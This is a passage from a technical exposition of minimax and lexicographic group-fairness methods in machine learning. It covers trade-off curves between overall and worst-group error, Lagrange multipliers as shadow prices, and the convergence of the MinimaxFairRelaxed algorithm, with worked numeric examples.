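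Diana and colleagues used training data to compare minimizing the largest group error (minimax) with requiring equal group errors. In predicting hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, requiring equal errors raised the error for winter and autumn to the minimax value and left the other two seasons unchanged. On the COMPAS data, which record arrests in Broward County, Florida, it raised every group's error. The task was to predict reoffending within two years, with groups defined by race and by sex. Group errors ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325 in the minimax model and were all between 0.38 and 0.39 in the equal-error model. Both models used the same type of classifier, so the difference came from the aim and the algorithm used for it.

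### Why the two highest errors often tie

Suppose a model has a single worst group and another model does better on that group. Mixing in a little of the other model lowers the worst group's error and changes the other groups' errors only slightly, so the original model was not minimax. A developer can keep mixing until another group's error rises to match the first group's falling error.

For example, take two models with errors of (0.10, 0.40, 0.05) and (0.30, 0.15, 0.08) on three groups. Choosing the second model at random two thirds of the time, and the first otherwise, gives errors of 0.233, 0.233 and 0.07. Any other mixture raises the error of one of the first two groups. The third group's error stays low because raising it would not lower the error of either other group. Diana and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted violent crime in US communities. Three groups of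 communities ended with nearly equal errors, and mostly white communities had a slightly lower error.

The argument does not apply if the worst group already has the lowest error that any model can give it. Abernethy and colleagues note this exception, and their drug-consumption results seem to be an example. The groups' log losses were about 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41 with every method they compared.

When one group is this hard to predict, minimax training concentrates on it almost exclusively. To counter this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest blending each group with the whole population, which replaces the group's error ε_k with (1 − p)ε_k + pε for some p between 0 and 1. In the three-model example, p = 0.1 still selects h3, but p = 0.2 selects h2. However, a developer who sets p rather than a limit on group error does not know how high any group's error might go.

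### What the last improvement costs

Under the minimax aim, even a tiny reduction in the worst group's error justifies any increase in the other groups' errors, up to the worst group's level. In the three-model example, moving from h2 to h3 lowers B's error by 0.02 and raises A's by 0.10.

Martinez and colleagues found that overall error rose steeply when they reduced the worst group's error on medical data. They compared ordinary training, training that samples every group equally, and minimax training. One task was to predict deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, with eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. Another was to identify seven types of skin lesion, with each type as its own group.

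| Task | Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Ordinary | 89.5% | 19.0% |
| Intensive care | Equal sampling | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Intensive care | Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% |
| Skin lesions | Ordinary | 78.5% | 2.6% |
| Skin lesions | Equal sampling | 70.1% | 52.6% |
| Skin lesions | Minimax | 64.7% | 56.9% |

Most of the worst group's improvement came from equal sampling. For skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy by 50 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 8.4. Minimax training then raised worst-group accuracy by another 4.3 points and lowered overall accuracy by another 5.4. The 4.3-point gain is uncertain because worst-group accuracy varied by several points between repeated splits of the data.

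These tasks are an unusually hard test of the minimax aim because the groups depend on the outcome the model predicts. When overall error and the worst group's error conflict this strongly, a slightly looser limit on the worst group's error would let the developer stop before the reduction that raises overall error the most. In predicting income, however, with men and women as the groups, all the methods had similar accuracy.

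A developer who insists on the minimax value still has to choose among minimax models such as m1 and m2. Setting γ = γ_min in the constrained problem selects m1 because it has the lower overall error (0.176, versus 0.236 for m2).

### Lexicographic fairness

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) questioned this way of breaking ties, which some of them had proposed, in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. They saw no reason to stop favouring the most disadvantaged groups once the highest group error had been minimised. Their alternative first minimises the highest group error. Among the models that achieve that minimum, it then minimises the second-highest, and so on.

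This rule selects m2, whose second-highest error is 0.22, over m1, whose second-highest error is 0.28. Minimising overall error favours m1 because A is the largest group. Lexicographic fairness does not depend on group size, so it would still select m2 if B were 1% of the population.

A limit on the second-highest error is awkward to enforce because it is not convex. Two models with errors of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) each have a second-highest error of 0, but an equal mixture of them has 0.25. Diana and colleagues get around this by limiting sums. At stage j, their algorithm finds the smallest value η_j for which some model satisfies

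ε_{i1}(h) + … + ε_{ir}(h) ≤ η_r for every set of r groups and every r ≤ j,

with η_1, …, η_{j−1} already fixed by the earlier stages. The largest sum of two errors is the highest error plus the second-highest. Once the highest is at its minimum, limiting this sum limits the second-highest. In the example with m1, m2 and m3, the limits are 0.30 for single groups, 0.52 for pairs and 0.74 for all three groups together.

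Stage j has one constraint for every set of up to j groups, or Σ_{r=1}^{j} C(K, r) in total, where C(K, r) is the number of ways to choose r groups from K. With three groups, there are 3 constraints at the first stage, 6 at the second and 7 at the third. The last stage has 2^K − 1 constraints, which is 1,023 for ten groups and more than a million for twenty, while the constrained problem has only K. The regulator can avoid checking every sum by sorting the group errors, comparing the sum of the r highest with η_r for each r, and putting all its weight on the largest violation.

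Small estimation errors cause a more serious problem. Suppose one model has errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0) on three groups and another has (0.502, 0, 0.5). Only the first model reaches the minimax value of 0.5. If the developer estimates this value as 0.501, an equal mixture of the two models, with errors of (0.501, 0.25, 0.25), becomes acceptable. The mixture then ranks higher under lexicographic fairness because its second-highest error is lower, so an estimation error of 0.001 raises the third group's error from 0 to 0.25.

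Diana and colleagues therefore accept a model if it is nearly optimal at each stage for some set of small errors in the stages before it. They prove that, with enough data from every group, a model that passes this test on the sample also approximately passes it on the population.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, showed that for mixtures of a finite list of models with known errors, a small enough numerical tolerance always gives a result close to the exact lexicographic one, but that for some other convex sets no tolerance is small enough. The guarantee does not cover sampling error, because a new sample changes the group errors.

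They also analysed a variant of MinimaxFair that weights each group by exp(c × its average error so far). For mixtures of models from a finite list, it approaches the lexicographic solution as c and the number of rounds grow. With a constant step size, the method can converge to a different minimax solution.

Lexicographic fairness repeats the minimax priority at every stage, so a tiny gain for the second-worst group can justify a large loss for a better-off group. Setting a separate limit for each group allows a compromise. With limits of 0.25 on A and B and 0.30 on C, the solution to the constrained problem is an equal mixture of m1 and m2. Its errors are 0.16 on A, 0.25 on B and 0.30 on C, and its overall error is 0.206.

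## 2020–2021: Why a slightly looser limit can lower overall error a great deal

Diana and colleagues let developers set the limit γ above the minimax value, γ_min. They wrote that this can be worthwhile because "small increases in γ can lead to large decreases in overall error". They did not say when this happens, but the answer follows from the shape of the trade-off curve.

### The trade-off curve

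For each limit γ, let V(γ) be the lowest overall error that a randomised model can reach within it:

V(γ) = min ε(h) subject to ε_k(h) ≤ γ for every group k.

Below γ_min, no model meets the limit, so V is undefined. From γ_min upward, V never rises as γ rises, because every model that meets a limit of 0.23 also meets a limit of 0.24. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) used the same argument for an earlier curve, the "fairness frontier", which shows how much error a model must add to reach each level of fairness.

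The curve stops falling at γ_max, the worst-group error of the model with the lowest overall error. Once the limit allows that model, loosening it further cannot lower overall error, so Diana and colleagues treat γ_max as the largest limit worth considering.

In the three-model example, γ_min is 0.22 and γ_max is 0.40.

| Limit γ | Best choice | Error on A | Error on B | V(γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
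| 0.22 | h3 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.220 |
| 0.23 | half h2, half h3 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.176 |
| 0.24 | h2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.132 |
| 0.32 | half h1, half h2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.131 |
| 0.40 | h1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 |

Raising the limit from 0.22 to 0.24 lowers overall error by 8.8 percentage points, while raising it further to 0.40 lowers the error by only another 0.2 points.

### Why equal steps gain less and less

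The gains shrink in this way for any set of models, provided that the developer can mix them. Let Q₁ be the best randomised model at limit γ₁ and Q₂ the best at limit γ₂. Use Q₁ with probability t and Q₂ otherwise. No group's error under this mixture exceeds tγ₁ + (1 − t)γ₂, and its overall error is tV(γ₁) + (1 − t)V(γ₂). The best model at the intermediate limit is at least as good as the mixture, so

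V(tγ₁ + (1 − t)γ₂) ≤ tV(γ₁) + (1 − t)V(γ₂).

This is the definition of a convex function. A straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve, and each increase in γ lowers overall error by no more than the previous increase of the same size.

Without mixtures, the curve in the example is a staircase. V stays at 0.220 until the limit reaches 0.24, then drops to 0.132 and stays there until the limit reaches 0.40. A developer who tried a limit of 0.23 would see no gain and might wrongly conclude that loosening the limit doesn't help.

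Some classes of deterministic models also have a convex curve. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, prove this for classes that allow "cutting and stitching", which means that for any two models in the class, the class also contains the model that uses one of them for people in any given region of the feature space and the other for everyone else. The proof also requires every single combination of features to have zero probability, so that the regions can be as fine as necessary. The developer can then replace the random draw with a rule that sends some people to h2 and the rest to h3, and choose the region so that every group's error is halfway between its errors under h2 and h3. Linear models don't meet the first condition, because stitching two of them together doesn't usually produce a linear model.

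Convexity alone guarantees only a proportional gain. If a developer loosens the limit by a ninth of the distance from γ_min to γ_max, overall error falls by at least a ninth of the total possible drop. In the three-model example, the step from 0.22 to 0.24 is a ninth of the distance but achieves 98% of the drop. Without h2, the curve would be a straight line from 0.220 to 0.130, and the same step would lower overall error by 1 point instead of 8.8. The large gain depends on h2 being a compromise model that does nearly as well as h3 on group B and nearly as well as h1 on group A.

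### The slope of the curve is a price

The multipliers measure how steep the curve is. Let λ*_k be the optimal multipliers at limit γ, and let Λ be their sum. By strong duality, V(γ) is the lowest value of the Lagrangian at those multipliers, so every model h satisfies

V(γ) ≤ ε(h) + Σ_k λ*_k (ε_k(h) − γ).

Now let h be the best model at some other limit γ′. Its overall error is V(γ′), and none of its group errors exceeds γ′. Substituting these facts and rearranging gives

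V(γ′) ≥ V(γ) − Λ(γ′ − γ).

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope −Λ that touches the curve at γ and never rises above it. Where the curve is smooth, the tangent is the only such line, so the slope of V there is −Λ. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, a textbook appendix, argues in the opposite direction, first proving that the optimal value is convex and then obtaining the multipliers from the line that touches it.

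The multipliers are summed because the same limit applies to every group. If each group has its own limit, λ_k alone is the rate at which the minimum overall error rises as group k's limit is tightened.

At a limit of 0.23 in the three-model example, A's error is 0.17, well below the limit, so A's multiplier is zero. The solution mixes h2 and h3, so the learner must be indifferent between them:

0.9 × 0.12 + (0.1 + λ_B) × 0.24 = 0.9 × 0.22 + (0.1 + λ_B) × 0.22.

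This gives λ_B = 4.4. It matches the table, where V falls by 0.088 as γ rises by 0.02, and 0.088/0.02 = 4.4. The same calculation with h1 and h2 gives a multiplier of 0.0125 between γ = 0.24 and 0.40. The curve has a corner at 0.24, where any multiplier from 0.0125 to 4.4 is optimal.

Economists call a multiplier of this kind a shadow price. Because the line lies on or below the curve, the multiplier gives an upper bound on how much overall error falls per unit of loosening the limit, and a lower bound on how much it rises per unit of tightening. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, likewise use the multipliers to measure how difficult the requirements are, since stricter requirements give larger multipliers.

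### What the price means for people

Suppose the three-model example describes 10,000 people, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. Loosening the limit from 0.22 to 0.24 adds 20 mistakes in B and removes 900 in A, which is 45 removed for each one added. Loosening it from 0.24 to 0.40 adds 160 mistakes in B and removes 180 in A, or 1.125 removed for each one added.

The same ratios appear in the training weights. When λ_B is 4.4, group B's total weight is 4.5 and group A's is 0.9. Dividing each total by the group's share of the population gives each member of B a weight of 4.5/0.1 = 45 and each member of A a weight of 0.9/0.9 = 1. A developer who chooses a limit between 0.22 and 0.24 is therefore acting as if one mistake in B were as bad as 45 in A.

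Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, recommend reading trained models in a similar way. They treat predictions as goods that a social planner hands out, and work out how much weight the planner must give each person for those predictions to be the best choice. Equal weights correspond to Bentham's utilitarianism, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person corresponds to the Rawlsian position. The multipliers show where a limit on group error falls between these two positions.

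A developer can also choose the penalty weight λ first, train a model with it, and see which limit the model meets. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses this approach to trace the trade-off between error and a measure of unfairness, with one tangent line for each value of λ. On a straight stretch of the curve, however, training a single model at each weight finds only the ends of the stretch. In the three-model example, the learner picks h1 when λ_B is below 0.0125, h2 when it is between 0.0125 and 4.4, and h3 when it is higher. B's error is then 0.40, 0.24 or 0.22, and no value of λ_B gives a single model with an error of 0.23 for B.

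These jumps do not occur with linear models under squared loss if the data make each group's error strictly convex. For two groups, Fallah and colleagues show that gradually moving weight from one group to the other traces the whole Pareto frontier, with one group's error falling as the other's rises.

### Why the curve can be steepest at the tightest limit

A model with one adjustable number, θ, shows how a very small relaxation can produce a large gain. The model predicts θ for everyone, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the true outcome. In group A, which is 90% of the population, every outcome is 0. In group B, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 2. The group errors are

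ε_A = θ² and ε_B = 1 + (θ − 1)².

Group B's error is at least 1 and equals 1 only when the prediction θ is 1, so γ_min = 1. At θ = 1, group A's error and overall error are also 1. With a limit of 1.01, the developer can lower θ to 0.9, which raises group B's error to 1.01 and lowers group A's to 0.81. Overall error falls by 0.17, to 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 1.01 = 0.83.

Write s for the slack, γ − 1. The best choice is θ = 1 − √s until s reaches 0.81, where θ is 0.1 and overall error is as low as it can be. Up to that point,

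V = 0.9(1 − √s)² + 0.1(1 + s) = 1 − 1.8√s + s,

and the multiplier on group B, which is minus the slope of V, is 0.9/√s − 1. Mixtures would not help, because squared loss is convex.

| Limit γ | θ | Overall error | Multiplier on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 0.99 | 0.982 | 89 |
| 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.830 | 8 |
| 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.680 | 3.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.8 |
| 1.81 | 0.10 | 0.190 | 0 |

The gain grows roughly like the square root of the slack, so a hundredth of the slack still gives about a tenth of the gain. This happens because group B starts at its own optimum. Near the bottom of a smooth bowl, a small step of size δ raises the loss by an amount proportional to δ², which is tiny. Group A is on the side of its bowl, where the same step lowers its loss in proportion to δ. If B's loss rises by bδ² and A's falls by aδ, slack of s allows a step of √(s/b), and overall error falls by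 about

p_A · a · √(s/b).

Here a = 2 and b = 1, which gives 1.8√s. The formula shows that the curve is steep when group A is a large share of the population, A's error falls quickly as the model moves away from B's optimum, and B's error is nearly flat around that optimum.

At γ = 1, no finite multiplier is optimal, because the curve is vertical there. Hounie and colleagues describe this pattern for typical learning problems, in which the multiplier grows without bound as the limit approaches the point where no model can meet it. The pattern is not universal, since a multiplier of 4.4 is enough even at γ_min in the three-model example.

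Overall error also falls at a finite rate as the limit loosens when the tightest limit comes from a tie between two groups, as it often does. Suppose that B is easier to predict, with an error of 0.5 + (θ − 1)². The minimax model is now θ = 0.75, where both groups have an error of 0.5625. B would do better with a higher θ, so lowering θ immediately raises its error. At this point, A's error falls by three units for each unit that B's rises, so overall error falls by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 units per unit of loosening. Loosening the limit by 0.01 lowers overall error by about 0.025, compared with 0.17 when B started at its optimum. That is still more than double the slack, but the largest gains occur only when the worst group's error is already as low as any available model can make it.

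### Similar curves for other fairness requirements

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, measured diminishing returns when they limited how far the distributions of predictions, instead of errors, could differ between groups. They measured this difference by comparing people at the same rank within each group. In simulations with two groups of equal size, allowing half the original difference removed almost half of it on new data, and added only about a quarter of the extra squared error that came with requiring no difference.

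The quarter follows from their formula for the best predictions. When difference is measured by the root-mean-square gap across ranks, the best adjustment shrinks the gap at every rank by the same factor. Halving the gap therefore takes half the change in predictions that exact parity requires, and under squared loss, half the change adds a quarter as much error. This curve is less extreme than the square-root example because its slope is finite even at exact parity. Both curves have their shape because small departures from an optimum add very little squared error.

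*A Flexible Fairness Framework with Surrogate Loss Reweighting for Addressing Sociodemographic Disparities* (2025) tested a compromise between ordinary and minimax training on the COMPAS reoffending data. The compromise had higher average accuracy than minimax training and slightly lower accuracy for the worst group, as the trade-off curve would suggest. It also had higher average accuracy than ordinary training. The trade-off cannot explain this, because no limit on group error can bring V below the error of the best unrestricted model. The gain over ordinary training must come from something else, such as a difference between the training loss and the accuracy measure, or chance variation in the test data.

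### When a looser limit gains little

If nearly the same model is best for both groups, loosening the limit can reduce overall error only slightly. In the original one-parameter example, the best θ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so the distance d between them is 1. For any distance d, overall error falls by a total of 0.81d² between γ_min and γ_max, which is 0.81 when d = 1 but only 0.0081 when d = 0.1. The curve is still vertical at γ_min when d = 0.1, so a steep slope at the tightest limit does not prove that a large drop in overall error is available. When d = 0, one model is best for both groups and the curve is flat, even though B's error is 1 and A's is 0.

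*Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for a different family of constraints. It defines the price of fairness as the increase in prediction error that the constraints cause, and shows that this increase is small when the most accurate answer is usually also the one the constraint favours. In that case, relaxing the constraint can reduce error only slightly.

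Loosening the limit also achieves nothing if it is already slack. In the three-model example, the limit is slack above 0.40, and the gains are negligible from 0.24 onwards. A developer who loosens the limit from 0.30 to 0.35 would find almost no improvement, even though the curve is steep between 0.22 and 0.24. The developer can therefore infer little about the rest of the curve from one such trial.

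The hard group may also make up most of the population. If B is 90% of the people in the three-model example and A is 10%, overall error is 0.370 for h1, 0.228 for h2 and 0.220 for h3, so h3 has both the lowest overall error and the lowest worst-group error. Ordinary training already favours B, and loosening the limit does not change which model is best.

Moving from h3 to h2 lowers A's error by five points for each point it adds to B's, so the effect on overall error depends on the sizes of the groups. When A's share of the population is p_A and B's is p_B, overall error falls by 5p_A − p_B for each unit of slack. This reduction is 4.4 when B is a tenth of the population, 2 when B is half, and zero when B is five sixths. If B's share is any larger, moving to h2 raises overall error.

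### Someone always pays for the gain

Whenever a looser limit lowers overall error, at least one group's error must rise above the old limit. Otherwise the new model would have met the old limit, and the developer would already have chosen it. The group whose error rises may not be the one that was worst off at the start. If group C has an error of 0.30 under every model, loosening the limit from 0.30 to 0.32 might let group B's error rise from 0.28 to 0.32, making B the new worst group.

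Loosening the limit can help many groups slightly while hurting a few badly. Hounie and colleagues found this in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The original constraint kept each client's loss close to the average, and their method relaxed it most for the clients where it was hardest to meet. They then ranked the clients by accuracy under each method and compared clients with the same rank.

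On one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, relaxing the constraint improved accuracy at 77% of the ranks, by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the largest loss was 10.0 points. On a version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, accuracy improved at 92% of the ranks, by at most 4.8 points, and the largest loss was 23.3 points. The constraint was not a fixed limit on group error, but the results are a warning for such limits too, because a fall in average error can look modest and harmless while a few groups lose a great deal of accuracy.

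Hu and Chen proved that, for support vector machines (a type of classifier), tightening a parity constraint, which limits differences between groups, can leave both groups with fewer favourable decisions and also raise the training loss. In those cases, returning to the looser constraint is better for both groups and for the developer. When the constraint instead limits each group's error, and the groups are disjoint and cover the population, loosening it can't benefit every group. Every solution is already Pareto-optimal in the group errors, meaning that one group's error can't fall unless another's rises. A developer who loosens the limit to 0.24 in the three-model example therefore has to justify 20 extra mistakes in group B, even though the population has 880 fewer overall.

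## 2020–2024: Solving the constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers

MinimaxFair finds the tightest limit that a class of models can meet. For looser limits, Diana and colleagues gave a second algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error at or below the limit γ.

### From the Lagrangian to weighted training

The Lagrangian charges the learner for each group above the limit and gives a refund for each group below it:

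F(λ, h) = ε(h) + Σ_k λ_k (ε_k(h) − γ), with every λ_k ≥ 0.

For disjoint groups that cover the population, ε(h) = Σ_k p_k ε_k(h), so collecting the terms for each group gives

F(λ, h) = Σ_k (p_k + λ_k) ε_k(h) − γ Σ_k λ_k.

The last term is the same for every model, so the learner only has to do ordinary training with weights p_k + λ_k. A mixture's score is the average of its components' scores, so no mixture can beat the best single model, and the learner doesn't need to search over mixtures.

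These weights are never negative, unlike those that equal error rates can require. The limit only caps each group's error, so the regulator can keep every λ_k at zero or above.

### Weights when groups overlap

With overlapping groups, the weighted sum of group errors no longer equals overall error, so Diana and colleagues work with individual losses. Person i's loss counts once in the overall error, with weight 1/n, and once in the error of each group they belong to, with weight 1/|G_k|. Their total weight in the Lagrangian is

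w_i = 1/n + Σ λ_k/|G_k|, summed over the groups that contain person i.

Suppose a population of 1,000 includes 500 women and 200 people over 60, and the multipliers are 0.5 for women and 1 for people over 60. A younger man has a weight of 0.001. A younger woman has 0.001 + 0.5/500 = 0.002, an older man has 0.001 + 1/200 = 0.006, and an older woman has 0.007, because she gets both additions.

Limits on the error for women and for older people do not limit the error for older women. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) retells an example in which a society is split equally between men and women and between two races, blue and green. A model wrongly jails all innocent blue men and green women, but no innocent green men or blue women. The rate of wrongful jailing is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people, so a 50% limit on each of those four groups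 would allow this model.

A developer can prevent this by treating each combination as a separate group with its own multiplier. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and eventually the regulator can't check them one by one. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) gives the regulator an optimisation routine as well, so that both players make about one call to a solver in each round.

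### MinimaxFairRelaxed step by step

1. Set λ_k = 0 for every group.
2. Train the model h_t that minimises Σ_k (p_k + λ_k) ε_k(h).
3. Measure each group's error under h_t, and add η_t × (ε_k(h_t) − γ) to that group's multiplier, where η_t is the step size.
4. Replace any negative multiplier with 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are T models.
6. Return the randomised model that draws from h_1, …, h_T with equal probability.

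The third step is gradient ascent, because F rises by ε_k(h) − γ for each unit added to λ_k. The first round is ordinary training. If the resulting model meets the limit, every multiplier stays at zero and the algorithm returns that model.

In the three-model example with γ = 0.23 and a fixed step size of 10, group A's error is below the limit under all three models, so λ_A stays at zero.

| Round | λ_B before training | Model | Error on B | Change in λ_B |
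|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | h1 | 0.40 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | h2 | 0.24 | +0.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | h2 | 0.24 | +0.1 |
| … | … | h2 | 0.24 | +0.1 |
| 28 | 4.3 | h2 | 0.24 | +0.1 |
| 29 | 4.4 | h3 | 0.22 | −0.1 |
| 30 | 4.3 | h2 | 0.24 | +0.1 |
| 31 | 4.4 | h3 | 0.22 | −0.1 |

In round 2, the weights are 0.9 on A and 1.8 on B. The weighted errors are 0.810 for h1, 0.540 for h2 and 0.594 for h3, so the learner picks h2. Group B's error is still 0.01 above the limit, so its multiplier rises by 0.1 a round until it reaches 4.4. At that value h2 and h3 tie (the table shows h3), and from then on the learner alternates between them.

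The value 4.4 is the negative of the slope of the trade-off curve at this limit. The exact solution is an equal mixture of h2 and h3, with an error of 0.23 on B and an overall error of 0.176. After 100 rounds, the algorithm has selected h1 once, h2 63 times and h3 36 times, giving a mixture with an error of 0.2344 on B and an overall error of 0.164. After 1,000 rounds, the error on B is 0.2304 and the overall error is 0.175. The overall error approaches the optimum from below because the mixture's error on B still slightly exceeds the limit.

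The size of this excess can be calculated from the multiplier, which starts at zero and changes each round by 10 times the amount by which B's error exceeds the limit. After 100 rounds the multiplier is 4.4, so the average excess is 4.4/(10 × 100) = 0.0044. With any fixed step size η, the mixture after T rounds exceeds the limit for group k by at most λ_k/(ηT), where λ_k is the final multiplier. This bound still holds when step 4 takes effect, because that step can only make the multiplier larger than the sum of the changes.

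If the multipliers stay bounded, the excess therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007) gives bounds of this kind for convex problems, using a fixed step size and averaged solutions. The multipliers stay bounded under Slater's condition, which here requires a model that keeps every group's error strictly below the limit.

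A developer who kept only the last model would get h2 or h3, depending on when the algorithm stopped. h2 breaks the limit, and h3 has an overall error of 0.220, well above what is needed to meet the limit. The algorithm alternates between them because there are only three models.

In the one-parameter example, where the best θ changes smoothly with the weights, the multiplier can converge instead. With a limit of 1.04 and the same step size, λ_B jumps to 7.7 after one round, then falls steadily and comes within 0.1 of its final value of 3.5 after 29 rounds. The last model then has θ close to the optimal 0.8, so the developer could use it alone.

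### Why the mixture approaches the solution

The convergence proof combines a guarantee for each player. Let h* be an optimal randomised model at limit γ, and let V(γ) be its overall error. Let ε, written without a model in brackets, be the tolerance that the developer will accept.

In each round, the learner picks the model with the lowest score, so F(λ_t, h_t) is at most F(λ_t, h*). Since h* meets the limit, its penalty is zero or negative, and its score is at most V(γ). The learner's score is therefore at most V(γ) in every round, whatever the regulator does.

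The regulator's regret is the amount by which the best fixed multipliers, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the ones it used. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied gradient steps against an objective that changes every round. Diana and colleagues use his result with the step size η_t = 1/√t, which bounds the total regret by

D²√T/2 + (√T − 1/2)S.

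Here D is the greatest distance between two allowed sets of multipliers, and S is a bound on the squared length of the gradient. The gradient has K entries, each between −1 and 1, so S = K. The proof considers only multipliers of length at most 1/ε and sets D = 1/ε. Dividing by T gives an average regret below

(1/ε² + 2K)/(2√T),

which equals ε when

T = (1/(4ε²)) × (1/ε² + 2K)².

After that many rounds, the average model h̄ and the average multipliers form an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε. Adding the two players' guarantees gives

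F(λ′, h̄) ≤ V(γ) + ε for every λ′ of length at most 1/ε.

When all the multipliers in λ′ are zero, this inequality means that the mixture's overall error is at most V(γ) + ε.

The regulator can bound the error on group k by putting its entire penalty weight, 1/ε, on that group. If the group's error exceeded the limit by more than ε, the penalty alone would be more than 1. A model that meets the limit never scores above 1, because losses are at most 1 and it incurs no penalty. The learner would therefore do better to switch to such a model than to exceed the limit by more than ε.

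That argument is exact for a perfect equilibrium, but an approximate one allows a small excess, which the inequality above limits to at most ε × (V(γ) + ε). This is below ε unless V(γ) is within ε of 1, which would mean that even the best permitted model is almost always wrong. In the three-model example with ε = 0.05, the excess is at most 0.05 × 0.226 = 0.011.

### How many rounds the guarantee requires

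With two groups and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × (400 + 4)² = 16,321,600 rounds, each requiring a full training run. At one second per run, that takes about six months. A tolerance of 0.1 requires 270,400 rounds, and 0.01 requires about 250 billion. Halving a small tolerance multiplies the number of rounds by about 64. Adding groups increases it much less, with ten groups at ε = 0.05 requiring 17.6 million rounds.

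The number of calls to the weighted learner does not depend on how many people are in the data or how many models are in the class. Diana and colleagues therefore call the algorithm oracle-efficient, meaning that it needs only a polynomial number of these calls. A limit on group error may make training much slower, but it does not make the problem fundamentally harder than weighted training.

The bound covers every possible data set and sequence of models, so it predicts running time poorly. In the three-model example with γ = 0.23, the mixture satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.05 after four rounds. It contains h1 once and h2 three times, giving an error of 0.28 on B, exactly 0.05 above the limit, and an overall error of 0.1315. Getting close to the exact solution takes longer. With steps of 1/√t, the multiplier takes about 45,000 rounds to reach 4.4, because h2 exceeds the limit by only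 0.01 and the steps keep shrinking. With a fixed step of 10, it reaches 4.4 in 28 rounds.

The choice of update also affects the guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues' exponentiated-gradient algorithm for bounded group loss stops within 4B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds, where K is the number of groups, B caps the sum of the multipliers, and ν is the most either player could still gain by changing strategy. With B = 20 and ν = 0.025, the resulting model's overall error is within 0.05 of the best achievable under the limit, and its worst group's error exceeds the limit by at most 0.0525. For two groups, this takes at most about 2.8 million rounds, roughly a sixth of the bound for MinimaxFairRelaxed. The algorithm also checks whether it can stop early, which MinimaxFairRelaxed does not.

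By weak duality, the learner's score in any round is a lower bound on V(γ), so a developer can compare it with the overall error of a mixture that meets the limit to check how close that mixture is to optimal. In round 2 of the trace, the score is 0.540 − 1.7 × 0.23 = 0.149. When λ_B reaches 4.4, the score is 1.188 − 4.4 × 0.23 = 0.176, which equals V(γ).

Giving the models unequal probabilities can also save rounds. *Multiple-response agents* (2025) describes a method for general optimisation problems that finds several nearly optimal responses to each setting of the Lagrange multipliers, then looks for the combination that best satisfies the constraints and the conditions for optimality. In tests, it typically found a feasible, approximate solution in a few tens of iterations.

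The three-model example shows why choosing the proportions helps. By round 29, the learner has produced all three models, and a small linear programme would find the exact solution, which is half h2 and half h3. The mixture that gives each round's model equal probability is still slightly over the limit after 1,000 rounds.

### The missing cap on the multipliers

The convergence proof limits the length of the multipliers to 1/ε, but the published steps only stop them from falling below zero. Without a cap, the algorithm doesn't ensure that every set of multipliers the regulator uses stays within distance D of every alternative, as the regret bound for shrinking steps requires. The proof also understates D, because two sets of non-negative multipliers of length 1/ε can be √2/ε apart if each puts all its weight on a different group. Correcting D raises the bound on the number of rounds from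 16.3 million to about 65 million.

A fixed step size removes the need for a cap. Write g_t for the list of the groups' excesses in round t, ε_k(h_t) − γ, and compare the regulator's multipliers with any fixed alternative λ′. One update satisfies

‖λ_{t+1} − λ′‖² ≤ ‖λ_t − λ′‖² − 2η(λ′ − λ_t)·g_t + η²‖g_t‖²,

because replacing negative multipliers with zero can only bring them closer to λ′. The middle term contains that round's regret. Adding up all the rounds cancels most of the distances and leaves

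total regret ≤ ‖λ′‖²/(2η) + ηKT/2.

Only the alternative λ′ has to be bounded, and the algorithm's multipliers can be any size. For alternatives of length up to 1/ε, the best fixed step size reduces the average regret to ε after K/ε⁴ rounds. With two groups and ε = 0.05, this takes 320,000 rounds with a step size of 0.025.

The other repair builds the cap into the algorithm. In *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification*, Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian (2024) keep the sum of the multipliers at or below a chosen B by moving them, after each step, to the nearest point that satisfies this cap. They prove the same bound as for Agarwal and colleagues' capped algorithm, an excess of at most (1 + 2ν)/B for every group.

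If the cap on the multiplier is too low, the algorithm can't enforce the limit. In the three-model example with γ = 0.23, the learner chooses h3 only once the multiplier reaches 4.4. With a cap of B = 4, it chooses h2 in every round after the first, and the mixture's error on group B approaches 0.24 as the algorithm runs.

### At the tightest limit

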